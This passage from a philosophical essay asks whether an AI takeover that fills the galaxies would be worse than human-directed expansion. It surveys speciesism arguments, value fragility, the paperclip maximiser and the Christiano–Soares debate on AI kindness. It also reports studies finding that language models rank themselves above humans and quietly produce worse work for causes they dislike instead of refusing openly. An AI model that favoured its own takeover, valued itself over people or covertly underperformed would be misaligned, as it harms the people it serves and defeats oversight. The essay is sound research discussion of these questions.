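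Williams's case for favouring humans over animals also depends partly on the fact that we have to decide how to treat animals and they can't answer back. He thinks it would be a serious ethical mistake for humans to take the same attitude to the aliens. An AI that could understand and offer justifications would be in the aliens' position, so even on his view we couldn't settle its future without listening to it.

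### Persons and possible persons

The moral philosopher Shelly Kagan long found Singer's charge of speciesism compelling but came to doubt it. He thinks that most of us aren't speciesists, because we favour *persons*. On a definition that Singer has endorsed, a person is a being aware of itself as existing over time. Kagan's view, which he calls modal personism, also gives special consideration to beings who are not persons but could have been, such as a human whose brain damage at birth rules out ever becoming one. Other sentient animals still count, but for less. Kagan isn't confident that the view can be defended. Singer replies in *Why Speciesism is Wrong* that Kagan has misconstrued both his argument and his principle of equal consideration.

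If an AI were a person in this sense, modal personism would give it the same standing as a human person, whatever it was made of. So the view offers no reason to prefer a galaxy of human persons to a galaxy of AI persons. It explains why people might rank a severely disabled human above a dog with similar abilities, but it doesn't support ranking humans above AIs that are at least as capable.

It is less clear how Kagan's view would treat an AI that isn't yet a person. McMahan, in *On ‘Modal Personism’*, notes that Kagan includes only non-persons who once had the potential for personhood and have lost it. If he included those who still have it, McMahan argues, the view would have implausible implications about abortion and some animals. Another critic raises the same problem about dogs, which would qualify once genetic enhancement could turn them into persons. The problem is worse for software,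 because engineers might be able to turn almost any program into a person by rewriting enough of it. Kagan could say that the rewritten program would be a new individual, but then he would need a theory of when a changed program is still the same individual.

### What the loyalty is to

People who say they are loyal to humanity may mean the individuals now alive, the human species, or human projects and traditions. These usually go together, but not over millions of years.

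Loyalty to living individuals is a strong reason to oppose a takeover that might kill them. It matters little to who settles distant galaxies long after they are dead, and it may even be a reason to develop AI faster. Barnett supposes that pausing AI for ten years would cut the risk of catastrophe from 2% to 1%. If AI-enabled medicine could otherwise have saved the roughly 68 million people who would die each year, the pause would lead to 680 million deaths, or about 8.3% of the world's population. This assumes that the medicine would arrive quickly and work on nearly everything, and the critic he was answering expected a pause to reduce the risk by much more. But both were counting the lives of people who already exist, and neither calculation gives a reason to prefer human expansion over AI expansion.

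A different problem with loyalty to the species is that our descendants might not remain *Homo sapiens*. New species generally take millions of years to form, but our descendants might change much faster if they redesigned their bodies or moved into computers. Someone loyal to *Homo sapiens* as a biological kind would then have no more reason to favour them than to favour AIs.

Savulescu imagined discovering that half the human population is made of silicon, and took our probable lack of concern as evidence that species doesn't matter to us. Grau replies that this shows only that the biologist's concept of a species doesn't matter to us. We would still call our silicon neighbours human in the everyday sense, which is older than genetics and carries moral meaning. Uploaded descendants might be human in this sense too. But presumably we would accept the neighbours because they had grown up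 among us and shared our lives, and an AI could in principle do the same.

Loyalty to human projects and traditions lasts longest. People may want someone to go on doing mathematics, playing music and arguing about justice, whatever their bodies are made of. Even if these activities changed beyond recognition over a million years, each generation would have inherited them from the last and changed them for reasons it accepted. Human-directed expansion could preserve that continuity if people still wanted it on reflection, whereas an AI that cared nothing for our projects would end it. This is a reason to care who directs the expansion even if the descendants aren't biologically human. But it applies equally to an AI that took up the same work and cared about it, so it supports favouring those who continue our projects, whether they are biological or machines.

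Loyalty to our traditions is still a form of partiality, and partiality has limits. Few people think parents may let a million strangers die to save their own child. If AIs would fill the galaxies with far better lives than our heirs would, this loyalty might justify keeping some of space for our heirs, but hardly all of it.

### Barnett's two scenarios

Barnett devised a test of how much people care about the human species. In scenario A, everyone alive gets an extra 100 years in utopia and then dies painlessly, after which sentient aliens colonise the world. In scenario B, everyone gets two more hellish years and then dies in pain, and a completely distinct set of biological humans replaces them. Barnett suspects that most people would much prefer A, even though humanity goes extinct in it.

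Barnett is probably right that most people would choose A, though he guessed this without running a survey. If so, most people wouldn't sacrifice everything for the survival of the species. But someone could care a great deal about the species and still choose A, because in B every living person gets two brutal years and a painful death instead of a century of happiness. The scenarios also leave out the third kind of loyalty. The new humans in B are strangers to us, so nobody in either scenario clearly carries on our traditions. Barnett himself says the choice doesn't apply directly to AI.

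A fairer test would give everyone the century of utopia and vary only who comes afterwards, which could be sentient aliens, humans who know nothing of our culture, or AIs who have inherited it. Choosing the humans or the AIs would show whether someone's loyalty was to the species or to the culture.

### What people say about extinction

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked 2,507 people in Britain and the United States related questions, using a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit with three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everybody. Most participants ranked them in that order, from best to worst. The researchers then asked those participants whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. People who think the loss of humanity's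 future matters most should choose the latter, a judgement the researchers describe as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

Different groups answered different versions of the question. The British sample had 1,251 people and the American one 855.

| Version of the question | Found extinction uniquely bad, Britain | Found extinction uniquely bad, US |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23% | 19% |
| The victims are zebras | 44% | 35% |
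| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
| Reminder of the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Survivors' descendants reach utopia | 77% | 67% |

In the standard version, most people seem to have been thinking about the victims. When the victims were zebras, more people treated the end of the species as the greater loss. Sterilisation had a similar effect in Britain, but in America its effect was not statistically significant. The promise of utopia made the largest difference, so people do care about what the future contains once someone draws their attention to it. But the utopia version also said that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture, so some of its effect may come from attachment to traditions.

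*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reported five studies with a total of 2,147 participants. In the three surveys, 66% to 70% of respondents said that human extinction within about a century would be bad.

| Survey | Participants | Bad | Good | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, 2022 | 185 | 68.6% | 6.5% | 24.9% |
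| China, 2023 | 143 | 69.9% | 9.1% | 21.0% |
| US, 2024 | 251 | 66.1% | 6.8% | 27.1% |

The reasons people endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who would die. The first suggests attachment to what humans have built, and the last concerns harm to individuals. The duty to future generations is harder to classify, since it could reflect concern for the species or for whoever lives later. People thought a painful extinction worse than a painless one, but on average they still considered a painless one bad, so harm to the living can't be their only reason.

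Most participants pictured a catastrophe that killed everybody, and the questions didn't mention AI successors, so we can't tell how many would feel differently if happy and cultured AIs took our place.

Surveys about the moral standing of AIs help a little more. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports how 767 members of the public rated the contribution of various capacities to a being's deserving at least some moral consideration. About 44% said that emotions contribute "a great deal", compared with 39% for the ability to have good or bad experiences and 25% for intelligence. These people apparently connect moral standing with the capacity to feel, which an AI might one day have. But nobody asked them to weigh an AI's interests against a human's, and most people in Caviola's chimpanzee experiment sided with the human.

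In a nationally representative American survey in 2023, 38% of adults supported legal rights for sentient AI, and 69% supported banning sentient AI. The figures add up to more than 100%, so some people must have supported both. They seem to think a sentient AI would deserve protection, but would rather nobody made one.

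## Whether goals alien to ours would leave the universe empty of value

Loyalty to humanity might justify keeping part of space for our heirs, but it doesn't show that AIs would waste the rest. People who think an AI takeover would lose nearly everything rely on the prediction that AIs with goals nobody chose would fill the galaxies with things of almost no value.

### Why value might be fragile

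Yudkowsky's essay *Value is Fragile* is the best-known argument for the forecast. He claims that a future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless the goals that shape it inherit, in detail, human morals and the standards people use to revise them. His reasoning has four steps.

1. Minds can want an enormous range of things, and only a small part of that range would lead to a good future.
2. A good future needs several ingredients at once, and losing just one of them can ruin it.
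3. A very powerful agent turns whatever it can reach into what it wants most, which leaves little room for anything it doesn't care about.
4. Good things don't appear by themselves. Somebody who values them has to bring them about.

To show how much one missing value could matter, Yudkowsky imagines three minds that share almost all human values. The first lacks our dislike of boredom, so it replays a single excellent experience until the end of time. The second wants the feelings that people enjoy but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything real, so it feels that it has helped a friend or made a great discovery when it has done neither. The third makes genuine discoveries but doesn't value experience, so nobody is there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky admits that consciousness still confuses him and that he doesn't know whether the third mind is possible.

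A utilitarian who thinks only pleasure matters could welcome the first two futures. Only the universe without any experience is empty of value on nearly every view. So how fragile value is depends partly on how its components combine.

Suppose a good future has ten ingredients, and an AI's goals have an even chance of including each one. If every ingredient contributes a tenth of the value, we should expect half the value to survive. If all ten are essential, the chance of getting them all is:

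0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.1%

Yudkowsky's view lies between these, because he thinks losing some ingredients would destroy all value and losing others wouldn't. With three essential ingredients, the chance is 12.5%. These figures also assume that the AI acquires each ingredient separately. An AI that learned its values from human writing might acquire most of them together or miss them all. The chance of a good result would then be close to one half, regardless of the number of ingredients.

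Yudkowsky argues that an intelligent mind need not get bored, because an efficient agent explores only until further searching isn't worthwhile and then repeats the best option it has found. Someone new to a city might try twenty restaurants and then eat at the best one every night for forty years. Most of us wouldn't, because we enjoy variety for its own sake, but he regards this as a quirk of our evolution. He is probably right that a powerful mind could lack it, but that doesn't tell us whether the AIs that companies build will lack it.

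Whether a powerful agent leaves room for anything else also depends on its goals. An AI that wanted only one perfect crystal could make it and leave the galaxies alone. But if an AI has several goals, one insatiable goal is enough to absorb all the spare resources.

### What the paperclip maximiser illustrates

The standard picture of an empty future is a universe full of paperclips. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) illustrated a completely arbitrary goal with an AI designed to make as many paperclips as possible. He imagined a well-meaning team making a big mistake in the AI's goal system, and the AI then converting first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories. He also warned of a subtler failure, a "false utopia" that we might now think desirable but has permanently lost something essential to human flourishing.

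The paperclip maximizer is a thought experiment, not a prediction. *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, a reference entry on it, explains that paperclips suited the example because nobody was likely to build an AI to maximize them and because they carry little emotional weight, unlike curing cancer or winning wars. Yudkowsky has since said that he meant an AI whose developers give it one goal but whose internal processes settle on another that looks arbitrary to humans, such as making tiny molecular squiggles. Many readers had instead taken the example as a warning about giving an AI a foolish instruction.

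The objection that no company would ask for a universe of paperclips therefore does not answer the thought experiment. But the thought experiment, like the orthogonality thesis, concerns only what is possible. We can learn how likely such minds are only by studying how people build AIs.

Christiano also objected to the example while explaining Hanson's and Sutton's views to Soares. He suggested treating "paperclip" as a stand-in for something that means nothing to humans but comes from the same sort of selection process that produced our own varied desires. The example then lost its force for him, and he went back to feeling that humans and AIs could have been in each other's position. Soares said he had written one of his parables as a fairly direct response to this idea. Christiano thought the parable was persuasive mostly because the AI's values sounded silly and it killed everyone along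 the way.

### Three ways an AI future could contain value

If AIs with goals alien to ours ruled the universe, their own lives might still go well. An AI that wanted paperclips might enjoy making them, and its enjoyment would have value even if the paperclips had none.

The rulers might produce by-product value by creating other beings whose lives go well, even though that isn't why they created them. For example, building factories around billions of stars would take a great deal of work, and the workers might be conscious and contented. In *Let's make paperclips!*, Arun suspects that a world committed to making paperclips would be "surprisingly rich".

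The rulers might also aim at something valuable, such as happy lives, friendship or art. As Christiano pointed out, an AI's aims can vary independently of its own experiences, so evidence about one is not evidence about the other.

In his 2024 post, Barnett argues that unaligned AIs could produce value in all three ways. He compares an AI's desire for a paperclip with a person's desire for a luxury wristwatch. Neither object seems morally important, but getting it can satisfy somebody who matters. He adds that, on a preference utilitarian view, it shouldn't matter much whether the AI is conscious.

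Barnett expects economics to mostly determine whether the workers are conscious. If conscious AIs produce goods more cheaply than unconscious ones, both humans and unaligned AIs will tend to use conscious AIs, so he sees little reason to expect more consciousness under human rule. This seems right only if the rulers don't care whether their workers are conscious. Suppose unconscious workers are 1% cheaper. An indifferent AI would use them everywhere, but people who wanted the galaxy to contain happy minds could easily afford the extra 1%. An indifferent AI would also use workers who suffered if they were cheaper.

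Barnett's argument about AIs' aims relies partly on the human concepts that AIs learn in training and partly on how little most people do for utilitarian goals. He says that, apart from having children, humans mostly create conscious beings to use them, as when they raise animals for meat. He also imagines that AIs that care less than we do about preserving nature might build data centres full of conscious minds on land that humans would have left wild. This example shows how an AI with unfamiliar values could do more good by utilitarian standards than people would, but only if the AI wants conscious minds in the data centres or puts them there by accident.

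The rulers' own welfare does not increase just because they control more territory. If a single AI controlled a million galaxies and was perfectly content, that would still be only one contented being. For this welfare to add much value, the AI would have to make a great many copies of itself or give itself experiences on an enormous scale.

### Whether the AIs would be conscious

Barnett's main evidence that AIs would be conscious comes from octopuses. Many people think both octopuses and humans are conscious, though their last common ancestor was a primitive worm that lived more than 530 million years ago, and their brains share almost no structures. If consciousness evolved more than once, it probably isn't a rare accident, and Barnett suspects it arises naturally in sufficiently complex minds. He expects that AIs trained to act in complicated physical environments would face some of the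 same pressures that animals did.

He also appeals to theories of consciousness. According to global workspace theory, a mental state becomes conscious when the brain makes its contents available to many specialised processes at once. Daniel Dennett's multiple drafts model explains consciousness through many parallel processes of interpretation, with no central place where everything comes together. A computer could in principle work in either way. But other theories are less favourable to AI. According to integrated information theory, consciousness depends on a system's physical structure, and the theory's leading proponents deny that ordinary digital computers could be conscious, whatever software they run.

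The octopus is weaker evidence than it first appears, because octopuses and humans are both animals with bodies to feed and protect. If consciousness evolved to meet those needs, it might evolve twice in animals and never appear in software that doesn't have them. AIs' statements about themselves don't help much, because a language model learns from the writing of people who describe their feelings, and it could produce similar descriptions whether or not it had any. Researchers have no agreed test for consciousness in today's AI systems, let alone in systems that nobody has built.

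Barnett considers someone who is certain that humans are conscious but only 70% sure that unaligned AIs would be. That doubt alone wouldn't make the AI future much worse in expectation. If conscious AIs had lives about 1.43 times as good as human lives, on average, they would make up the difference:

0.7 × 1.43 ≈ 1

So moderate uncertainty about whether AIs would be conscious can't support the claim that an AI future would be nearly worthless. That claim requires near certainty that the AIs would feel nothing, and the evidence doesn't justify that much confidence.

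Humans would share some of this uncertainty, since most of the minds in a large human-directed future would probably be digital too. But humans could investigate which kinds of machine were conscious before building trillions of them. AIs that didn't care about consciousness would have no reason to investigate this.

### Value that somebody aims at

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to Barnett that by-product value hardly matters. He expects the vast majority of value in any future to come from agents deliberately trying to create it, since a being designed to have the best possible life could contain much more value per unit of computing power than one designed to run a factory. He also expects production to use only a tiny fraction of the available computing power.

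A simple model shows how much depends on the size of this difference. Let by-product value be worth 1 for each unit of resources, and let resources aimed directly at value be worth *D*. If a share *f* of all resources is aimed at value:

total value = *f* × *D* + (1 − *f*) × 1

The table compares a future that aims 1% of its resources at value with a future that aims none.

| Density of directly pursued value (*D*) | Total when 1% of resources aim at value | Total when none do | Second total as a share of the first |
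|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 1 | 92% |
| 1,000 | 10.99 | 1 | 9% |
| 1,000,000 | 10,001 | 1 | 0.01% |

If deliberate effort is only ten times as productive of value as activity with other aims, a future in which nobody tries to create value is almost as good as one in which a small minority does. If it is a million times as productive, the happiness of workers hardly matters compared with whether anyone is trying to create good lives. Nobody knows the true figure, but Greenblatt is convincing on the general point that an economy designed to produce something else is unlikely to produce nearly as much happiness as the same resources could.

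Barnett answered that Greenblatt was underrating consumption, by which he meant agents satisfying their own preferences, including the preference to be happy. An AI might use its resources to give itself an extremely intense good experience, which a utilitarian would value just as much as one that an altruist gives to somebody else. Selfish consumption could therefore produce a great deal of value per unit of resources.

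This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that only altruism creates dense value. Greenblatt answered that selfish agents have no reason to create more beings like themselves, so they would use the universe very inefficiently. He also expected current training methods to give AIs preferences about outcomes in the world, not about their own experiences. Barnett pointed out that the argument about selfish agents also applies to humans. A human-run future might consist of about ten billion very rich people, while an AI-run future might have a far larger population with less wealth each, which a total utilitarian could prefer. Greenblatt thought the value in either case would be negligible compared with what people would create by deliberately devoting resources to it.

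Even if he is right about that, someone still has to show that humans are more likely than AIs to have this purpose. Greenblatt said he wasn't making the full case. He expects thoughtful humans to converge substantially on something like his own broadly utilitarian views after long reflection. He expects less agreement from AIs, because training may leave them with complicated values that are slightly wrong in particular ways. He also said that two agents who both want to create good experiences could disagree about which experiences are best, and that one agent's choices might be a hundred times less valuable by the other's standards, or worse. This possibility makes good intentions less reassuring in other people as well as in AIs.

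### What slight kindness would decide

An AI might care a little about us without caring about the things that would make distant galaxies valuable. In 2023, Christiano and Soares debated how likely AIs are to have this slight kindness. Christiano defined kindness as wanting whatever weak agents exist to get what they want, and he measured it by the share of resources an agent would spend on it. He thinks humanity would spend well over a millionth of its resources this way. He understood Soares and Yudkowsky to be about 90% confident that an AI would spend less than a trillionth.

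Christiano found such confidence surprising because humans, the only example we have of a highly intelligent species, are at least a million times kinder than that. Human preferences are a messy collection, and the messier a mind's preferences are, the more likely it is that one of them is kind. Yudkowsky had listed accidents of history that made humans kind, such as our need to trade favours and our use of empathy to understand one another. Christiano thought the length of this list weakened Yudkowsky's case, because if many different things can produce kindness, other minds will probably have some of them. Developers also train AIs to imitate humans and to seem kind.

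Soares replied that there are many ways to satisfy a weak agent's preferences, and most of them would not be good for us. An AI might grant everyone's wishes and leave only the most careful people alive and well. He also doubted that humans are kind in quite the sense Christiano meant. He guessed that if we met a young alien civilisation, we would want to teach it the meaning of friendship, not just give it what it asked for. Christiano answered that ordinary people who saw that their help was unwelcome would try something else. By the end, Soares had moved somewhat towards thinking that AIs might keep humans around and change them in unwelcome ways, instead of killing everyone.

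Another participant observed that humans do spend more than a millionth of their resources on protecting animals, but far more on eating them. Someone else asked why an AI with a trace of human kindness wouldn't also have a trace of human cruelty. In a later discussion, someone argued that competition would remove such faint preferences, because AIs that spent nothing on humans would have slightly more to spend on expanding.

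Suppose Christiano is right, and the AIs that take over devote one trillionth of their resources to the people alive at the time. With Bostrom's figure for the Virgo Supercluster, this comes to:

10¹³ stars × 10⁻¹² = 10 stars

Ten stars would be more than enough for everyone now alive to live in great luxury. The AIs would still use the other 9,999,999,999,990 stars for whatever they cared about most. Kindness towards existing beings also gives an AI no reason to create new ones, so a kind AI could leave the solar system in peace and still not fill the rest of the supercluster with life.

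Christiano and Soares disagreed more about whether humans would survive an AI takeover than about what would happen to distant galaxies. Christiano thinks a takeover would have about a 50% chance of killing billions of people. But he called Soares's broader claim, that AIs won't have cosmopolitan values by default, more important and easier to defend, because it helps explain why handing over the universe would be such a weighty decision even if everyone survived.

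### What current AIs appear to value

Researchers have begun to measure what language models prefer. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote descriptions of 500 possible states of the world, ranging from "You receive a pet parrot" to AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed pairs of these to 23 language models, 18 open-source and 5 proprietary, and made each model choose the one it would prefer. They repeated the questions with the options in the opposite order, and then fitted a statistical model that gives each outcome *x* an average utility *μ*(*x*) and a variance *σ*²(*x*). The probability that a language model prefers *x* to *y* is then:

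P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (*μ*(*x*) − *μ*(*y*)) / √(*σ*²(*x*) + *σ*²(*y*)) )

Here Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which turns a difference in utility into a probability. If the formula predicts a model's choices well, those choices fit a single ranking.

Larger models' preferences fitted a utility function better. These models were more decisive and less often had preferences that ran in a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. In the largest models, such cycles appeared in fewer than 1% of sets of three outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems had emerged in a meaningful sense, and that some were disturbing, including cases in which an AI valued itself above humans.

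These results don't look much like the random goals in Yudkowsky's argument. Caring too much about oneself is a familiar human fault, and people do care about outcomes such as owning a parrot or having property rights. But the researchers chose the outcomes, so even a model that secretly wanted molecular squiggles would have had to rank things that humans had thought of.

Later work challenges the conclusion itself. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) tests coherence by gradually varying one feature of a statement and checking whether the model's preference moves steadily in the expected direction. For example, someone who prefers saving ten people to saving five should also prefer saving twenty to saving ten. Current models were substantially less coherent on such tests than earlier work had suggested. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) objects that Mazeika's team treated leftover inconsistencies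 as random noise, and argues that a model's preferences change with its deployment context.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether the stated preferences motivate behavior. They first ranked outcomes for seven models, and the rankings predicted new choices with 94.4% accuracy on average. Then they gave the models four kinds of writing task, including essays and translations, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their entry won a competition. The model had ranked that outcome either highly or near the bottom. A panel of three AI judges compared the two pieces of writing without knowing which outcome each was written for. For comparison, they also tried other changes to the instructions.

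| Change to the instructions | Which version's win rate | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome instead of low-ranked | High-ranked | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Appeal for greater effort added | With appeal | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" writer instead of "skilled" | World-class | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful cause instead of no cause | Harmful cause | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

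The models wrote better when someone urged them to, but offering an outcome they had said they preferred worked no better than offering nothing. Zhou and Ackerman concluded that coherent choices in a questionnaire are not good evidence of goals that guide behaviour elsewhere. But a model might not treat an imaginary sponsor as real, and a short essay gives it little opportunity to pursue a goal. Still, the study weakens both sides' use of the earlier findings, because a model's stated concern for human lives may have as little effect on its work as its stated selfishness.

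### Whether training produces the intended goals

The disagreement about kindness comes partly from two views of how training fails. In the first, which fits Barnett's optimism, the AI ends up with an inaccurate version of what its developers wanted, so it probably keeps some concern for people. In the second, which fits the squiggle maximiser, training produces a capable mind whose goals have no connection with anything the developers intended. The first kind of failure could still be very bad if value is as fragile as Yudkowsky thinks, but it would be much less likely to leave the universe without any feeling.

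Current evidence gives some support to the first picture. In a case study, Mazeika and colleagues adjusted a model's preferences to match those of a citizens' assembly. This reduced the model's political bias, including in situations outside the training examples. But they also found self-regarding preferences in models that developers had already trained to behave well.

Zhou and Ackerman's results for harmful causes are also mixed evidence on whether good values will generalise. The researchers picked causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, and removed the cases in which a model refused to write. In the remaining cases, the models tended to produce worse work when success would fund the harmful cause. An aversion to harm had apparently spread from refusing requests to writing essays, which is encouraging. But developers presumably want a model to refuse openly,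 not to do a worse job without telling anyone.

### How far the evidence reaches

None of these models could settle another planet. An AI able to do so would need to pursue plans over centuries, and it might redesign itself or build successors many times. If the preferences of today's models depend on context, researchers who measure them with a questionnaire may learn little about which preferences would eventually prevail.

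Greater coherence could also make value more fragile. A mind with weak and inconsistent preferences doesn't push any of them to an extreme, so its mistakes tend to stay small. Mazeika and colleagues found that coherence increased with scale, and if that trend continues, more capable AIs will pursue their goals more single-mindedly. Carlsmith's argument about slightly wrong values would then apply more strongly to them.

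The goals such an AI had when it took over might last. Bostrom argued that an agent with a clear top goal won't deliberately change it, because it would expect the change to make it achieve less of what it now wants. He thought this applied less to humans, who often have no identifiable top goal. AIs developed from today's language models might also lack one, and their values could keep changing for a long time. They might come to care more about other minds as they reflected, as some human societies have. But AIs that put all their resources into growth would spread faster than AIs that used some to create happy lives, so concern for other minds might instead decline.

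The evidence therefore doesn't justify near-certainty that AI-directed expansion would be empty of value. AIs that learn from human writing are unlikely to be random samples from all possible minds, and some of them may be conscious. But someone would probably have to create most of the value in a large future deliberately, and no experiment has yet shown that an AI cares enough about the flourishing of other minds to devote a galaxy's resources to it.

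## How much value human-directed expansion would itself produce

If most of the value in a large future has to be created deliberately, we should ask whether humans would create it. Barnett's charge of bias could succeed even if AIs would do very little good with the universe, because humans might do very little too. Someone who has examined their pessimism about AIs but not their optimism about humans may still be favouring their own kind.

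The philosopher William MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, a series of essays he wrote partly with Fin Moorhouse, has modest expectations of human rule. He thinks humanity has a better than 80% chance of getting through this century without extinction or a permanent loss of control. But he expects the future we would then get to be less than 10% as good as the best one we could feasibly reach. Taking 80% and 10% as exact:

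gain from making survival certain = 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02

gain from making every surviving future as good as possible = 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72

The second gain is 36 times the first. But improving the future may also be harder than surviving, so MacAskill concludes that the two are about equally high priorities. His calculation assumes the future after an AI takeover would be worth roughly nothing, an assumption Barnett questions. If human-directed expansion would achieve only a tenth of the possible value, AI-directed expansion would need to achieve only that much to equal it.

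In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), another essay in the series, MacAskill, like Barnett, accepts that anyone who calls AI takeover bad in the long term must judge an AI civilisation to be worse than a human one. He suspects most readers will make that judgement. But he sees no strong reason to be willing to compare humans with AIs but not, say, a US-dominated future with a China-dominated one.

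### Why a very good future may be a narrow target

In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill measure value with gambles, as Christiano does. They call a future "mostly great" if it is worth at least half as much as the best feasible one, which makes it at least as good as a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction. They describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy people who live as they like, without war, on a restored Earth where animals and digital minds hardly suffer. They doubt that this future is mostly great, even though most of us would be delighted with it.

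One reason is scale. They estimate that our descendants could affect about 20 billion galaxies. If value grows in proportion to the resources used well, an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the possible value.

How those resources are used matters as much as their quantity. People who agree on everyday improvements, such as curing a disease, could disagree completely about what to do with a galaxy, like the two kinds of utilitarian in Carlsmith's example.

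Moorhouse and MacAskill also suggest that the value of a future may be the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity. In one of their examples, six factors average 0.78 but multiply to only 0.02, because one of them is 0.03. Yudkowsky fears this kind of fragility under AI rule, but it applies no matter who is in charge.

Some moral views limit how much good humanity can do, so a fairly small civilisation could come close to that limit. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that most of these views are hard to satisfy too. One natural version measures good and bad things on separate scales. On that version, a civilisation spread over 10²² stars would fail to be mostly great if it used even one part in 10²² of its resources for something bad.

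The reply *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that the model of multiplied factors leaves out futures with negative value, which people could easily produce. It also points out that with hundreds of factors, an average future might have only 10⁻²⁰ of the best one's value, so MacAskill understates what his reasoning implies. But the factors are probably correlated, as are the ingredients of value that an AI might learn together.

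A contributor to *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* points out that even our own world with all its pain removed might achieve only "a tiny fraction of the best future", so the phrase shouldn't make us picture a wasteland. Someone who would refuse to gamble a common-sense utopia for a chance of something far better may have less demanding values than a total utilitarian. By those values, human rule would look much better than MacAskill's 10%, but little would be lost if AIs took the distant galaxies and left humans a few stars.

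### Whether people would agree on what is good

A narrow target isn't necessarily hard to hit. Very few arrangements of metal can fly, yet planes are common because engineers aim for flight. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), also by Moorhouse and MacAskill, is about whether people would similarly aim for a near-best future.

They doubt that most powerful people would come to hold the right moral view and act on it. Present agreement about the value of health and wealth is weak evidence that they would, because these things help with almost any goal. Two people who start at the same place will still be close together after each walks ten metres, but they may be very far apart after a hundred miles. Advanced AI could let people reflect on their values for the equivalent of millions of years, so their values could diverge in the same way.

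Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that the prospects are poor whether or not moral truths exist. If they exist, they may seem so alien that people won't want to act on them. If they don't, there is no shared answer for people who reflect in different ways to converge on. As Greenblatt also noted, even people who agreed to create good experiences could disagree about which experiences are best.

Moorhouse and MacAskill consider three possibilities: hardly any minds with different starting preferences might converge, humans might converge with one another while AIs and aliens end up elsewhere, or many humans, AIs and aliens might all converge. Greenblatt's hope that reflection would bring humans together more than AIs fits the second, which Moorhouse and MacAskill think is less plausible than people assume. Shared human preferences seem too vague to lead everyone to one small target. If something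 else leads humans there, such as the strength of the arguments or the nature of good experiences, it might lead AIs there too.

This weakens a common reason for trusting humans but doesn't remove it, because some AIs might understand the same arguments without caring about them. Shared human sympathies may also be enough to reach a very good future if such futures are less rare than Moorhouse and MacAskill think.

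### How much a few altruists could do

Barnett objects more directly to human rule, arguing that very few people are moved by utilitarian aims. Most people pursue comfort, status and the welfare of those close to them, and have never shown much interest in filling the universe with happy strangers.

Data on charity support him. Forethought puts the total wealth of billionaires at about $16 trillion. A 5% return would be $800 billion a year, and billionaires give away about $50 billion, or 6% of that. The utilitarian share is presumably smaller still, since much of this giving has other motives. In the discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, someone observed that people count more things as basic needs as they get richer. Two hundred years ago, nobody would have thought air conditioning was a necessity.

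However, people's current spending may be a poor guide to how they would use a galaxy's resources. An extra million dollars can make an ordinary person's life much better, but an extra star would add almost nothing to the comfort of someone who already owned a thousand, so even a weak wish to do good could determine how that person used nearly all their resources. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this is a good argument for expecting more altruism, but not for expecting most spending to be altruistic. Some selfish wishes have no limit. For example, a person might want endless copies of himself or a larger galactic monument than his rival's.

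Moorhouse and MacAskill are more hopeful about trade between people with different moral views. Suppose most people want a common-sense utopia and a small group wants to maximise total well-being. The majority could take the Milky Way and the minority could take the other reachable galaxies, and both would get nearly everything they wanted. They guess that altruists would be about ten times as common among people with an unlimited appetite for resources as in the whole population. If 1% of people were altruists, they would make up about 10% of those competing for distant galaxies.

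Trade works less well when both groups want as much of the universe as possible, because neither has much to offer that it doesn't value highly itself. Threats are a more serious problem. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to torment vast numbers of them unless people who do care gave up their galaxies. A majority could also ban what a minority most wants to create.

After weighing all this, MacAskill raised his estimate of the future's expected value, if humanity survives, from less than 1% to 5–10% of what it could be. The case for trade doesn't require the traders to be human, so AIs with varied goals could make similar bargains, but a single AI that had seized everything would have nobody to bargain with.

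### What factory farming suggests about human rule

Factory farming is one large example of how humans treat minds that are useful to them and can't object. It didn't exist in 1900. By 2025, on Forethought's figures, factory farms were slaughtering more than 70 billion land animals a year. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the suffering that animal farming causes may cancel most or all of the gains in human well-being over recent centuries.

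Animal suffering in meat production is a by-product of the demand for cheap meat. Hardly any of the people responsible want animals to suffer. Greater wealth hasn't ended the suffering, because richer people have mostly bought more meat.

Digital minds could end up in a similar position. If their owners can do what they like with them, nobody has to take their interests into account. Slaves, workers and women gained rights partly by protesting and organising, which chickens can't do. Digital workers might not draw attention to their treatment either, because engineers might design them never to complain.

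But the analogy is imperfect, because farmers have to work with animals that evolved the capacity to suffer, whereas a company could design digital workers to be happy or to feel nothing, perhaps at no extra cost. If better treatment were cheap, the minority of people who cared could also pay everyone else to provide it. Some people already campaign and pass laws to protect animals, which AIs indifferent to suffering would not do. So factory farming is good evidence that human rule could do great harm by accident, but it doesn't show that AIs would do less.

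### Rule by one person or a small group

So far "human-directed" has meant that many people have a say. AI might let one person or a small group take control of the world by replacing soldiers and officials with obedient machines. The machines would still do what a human wanted, but nearly all humans would have no say.

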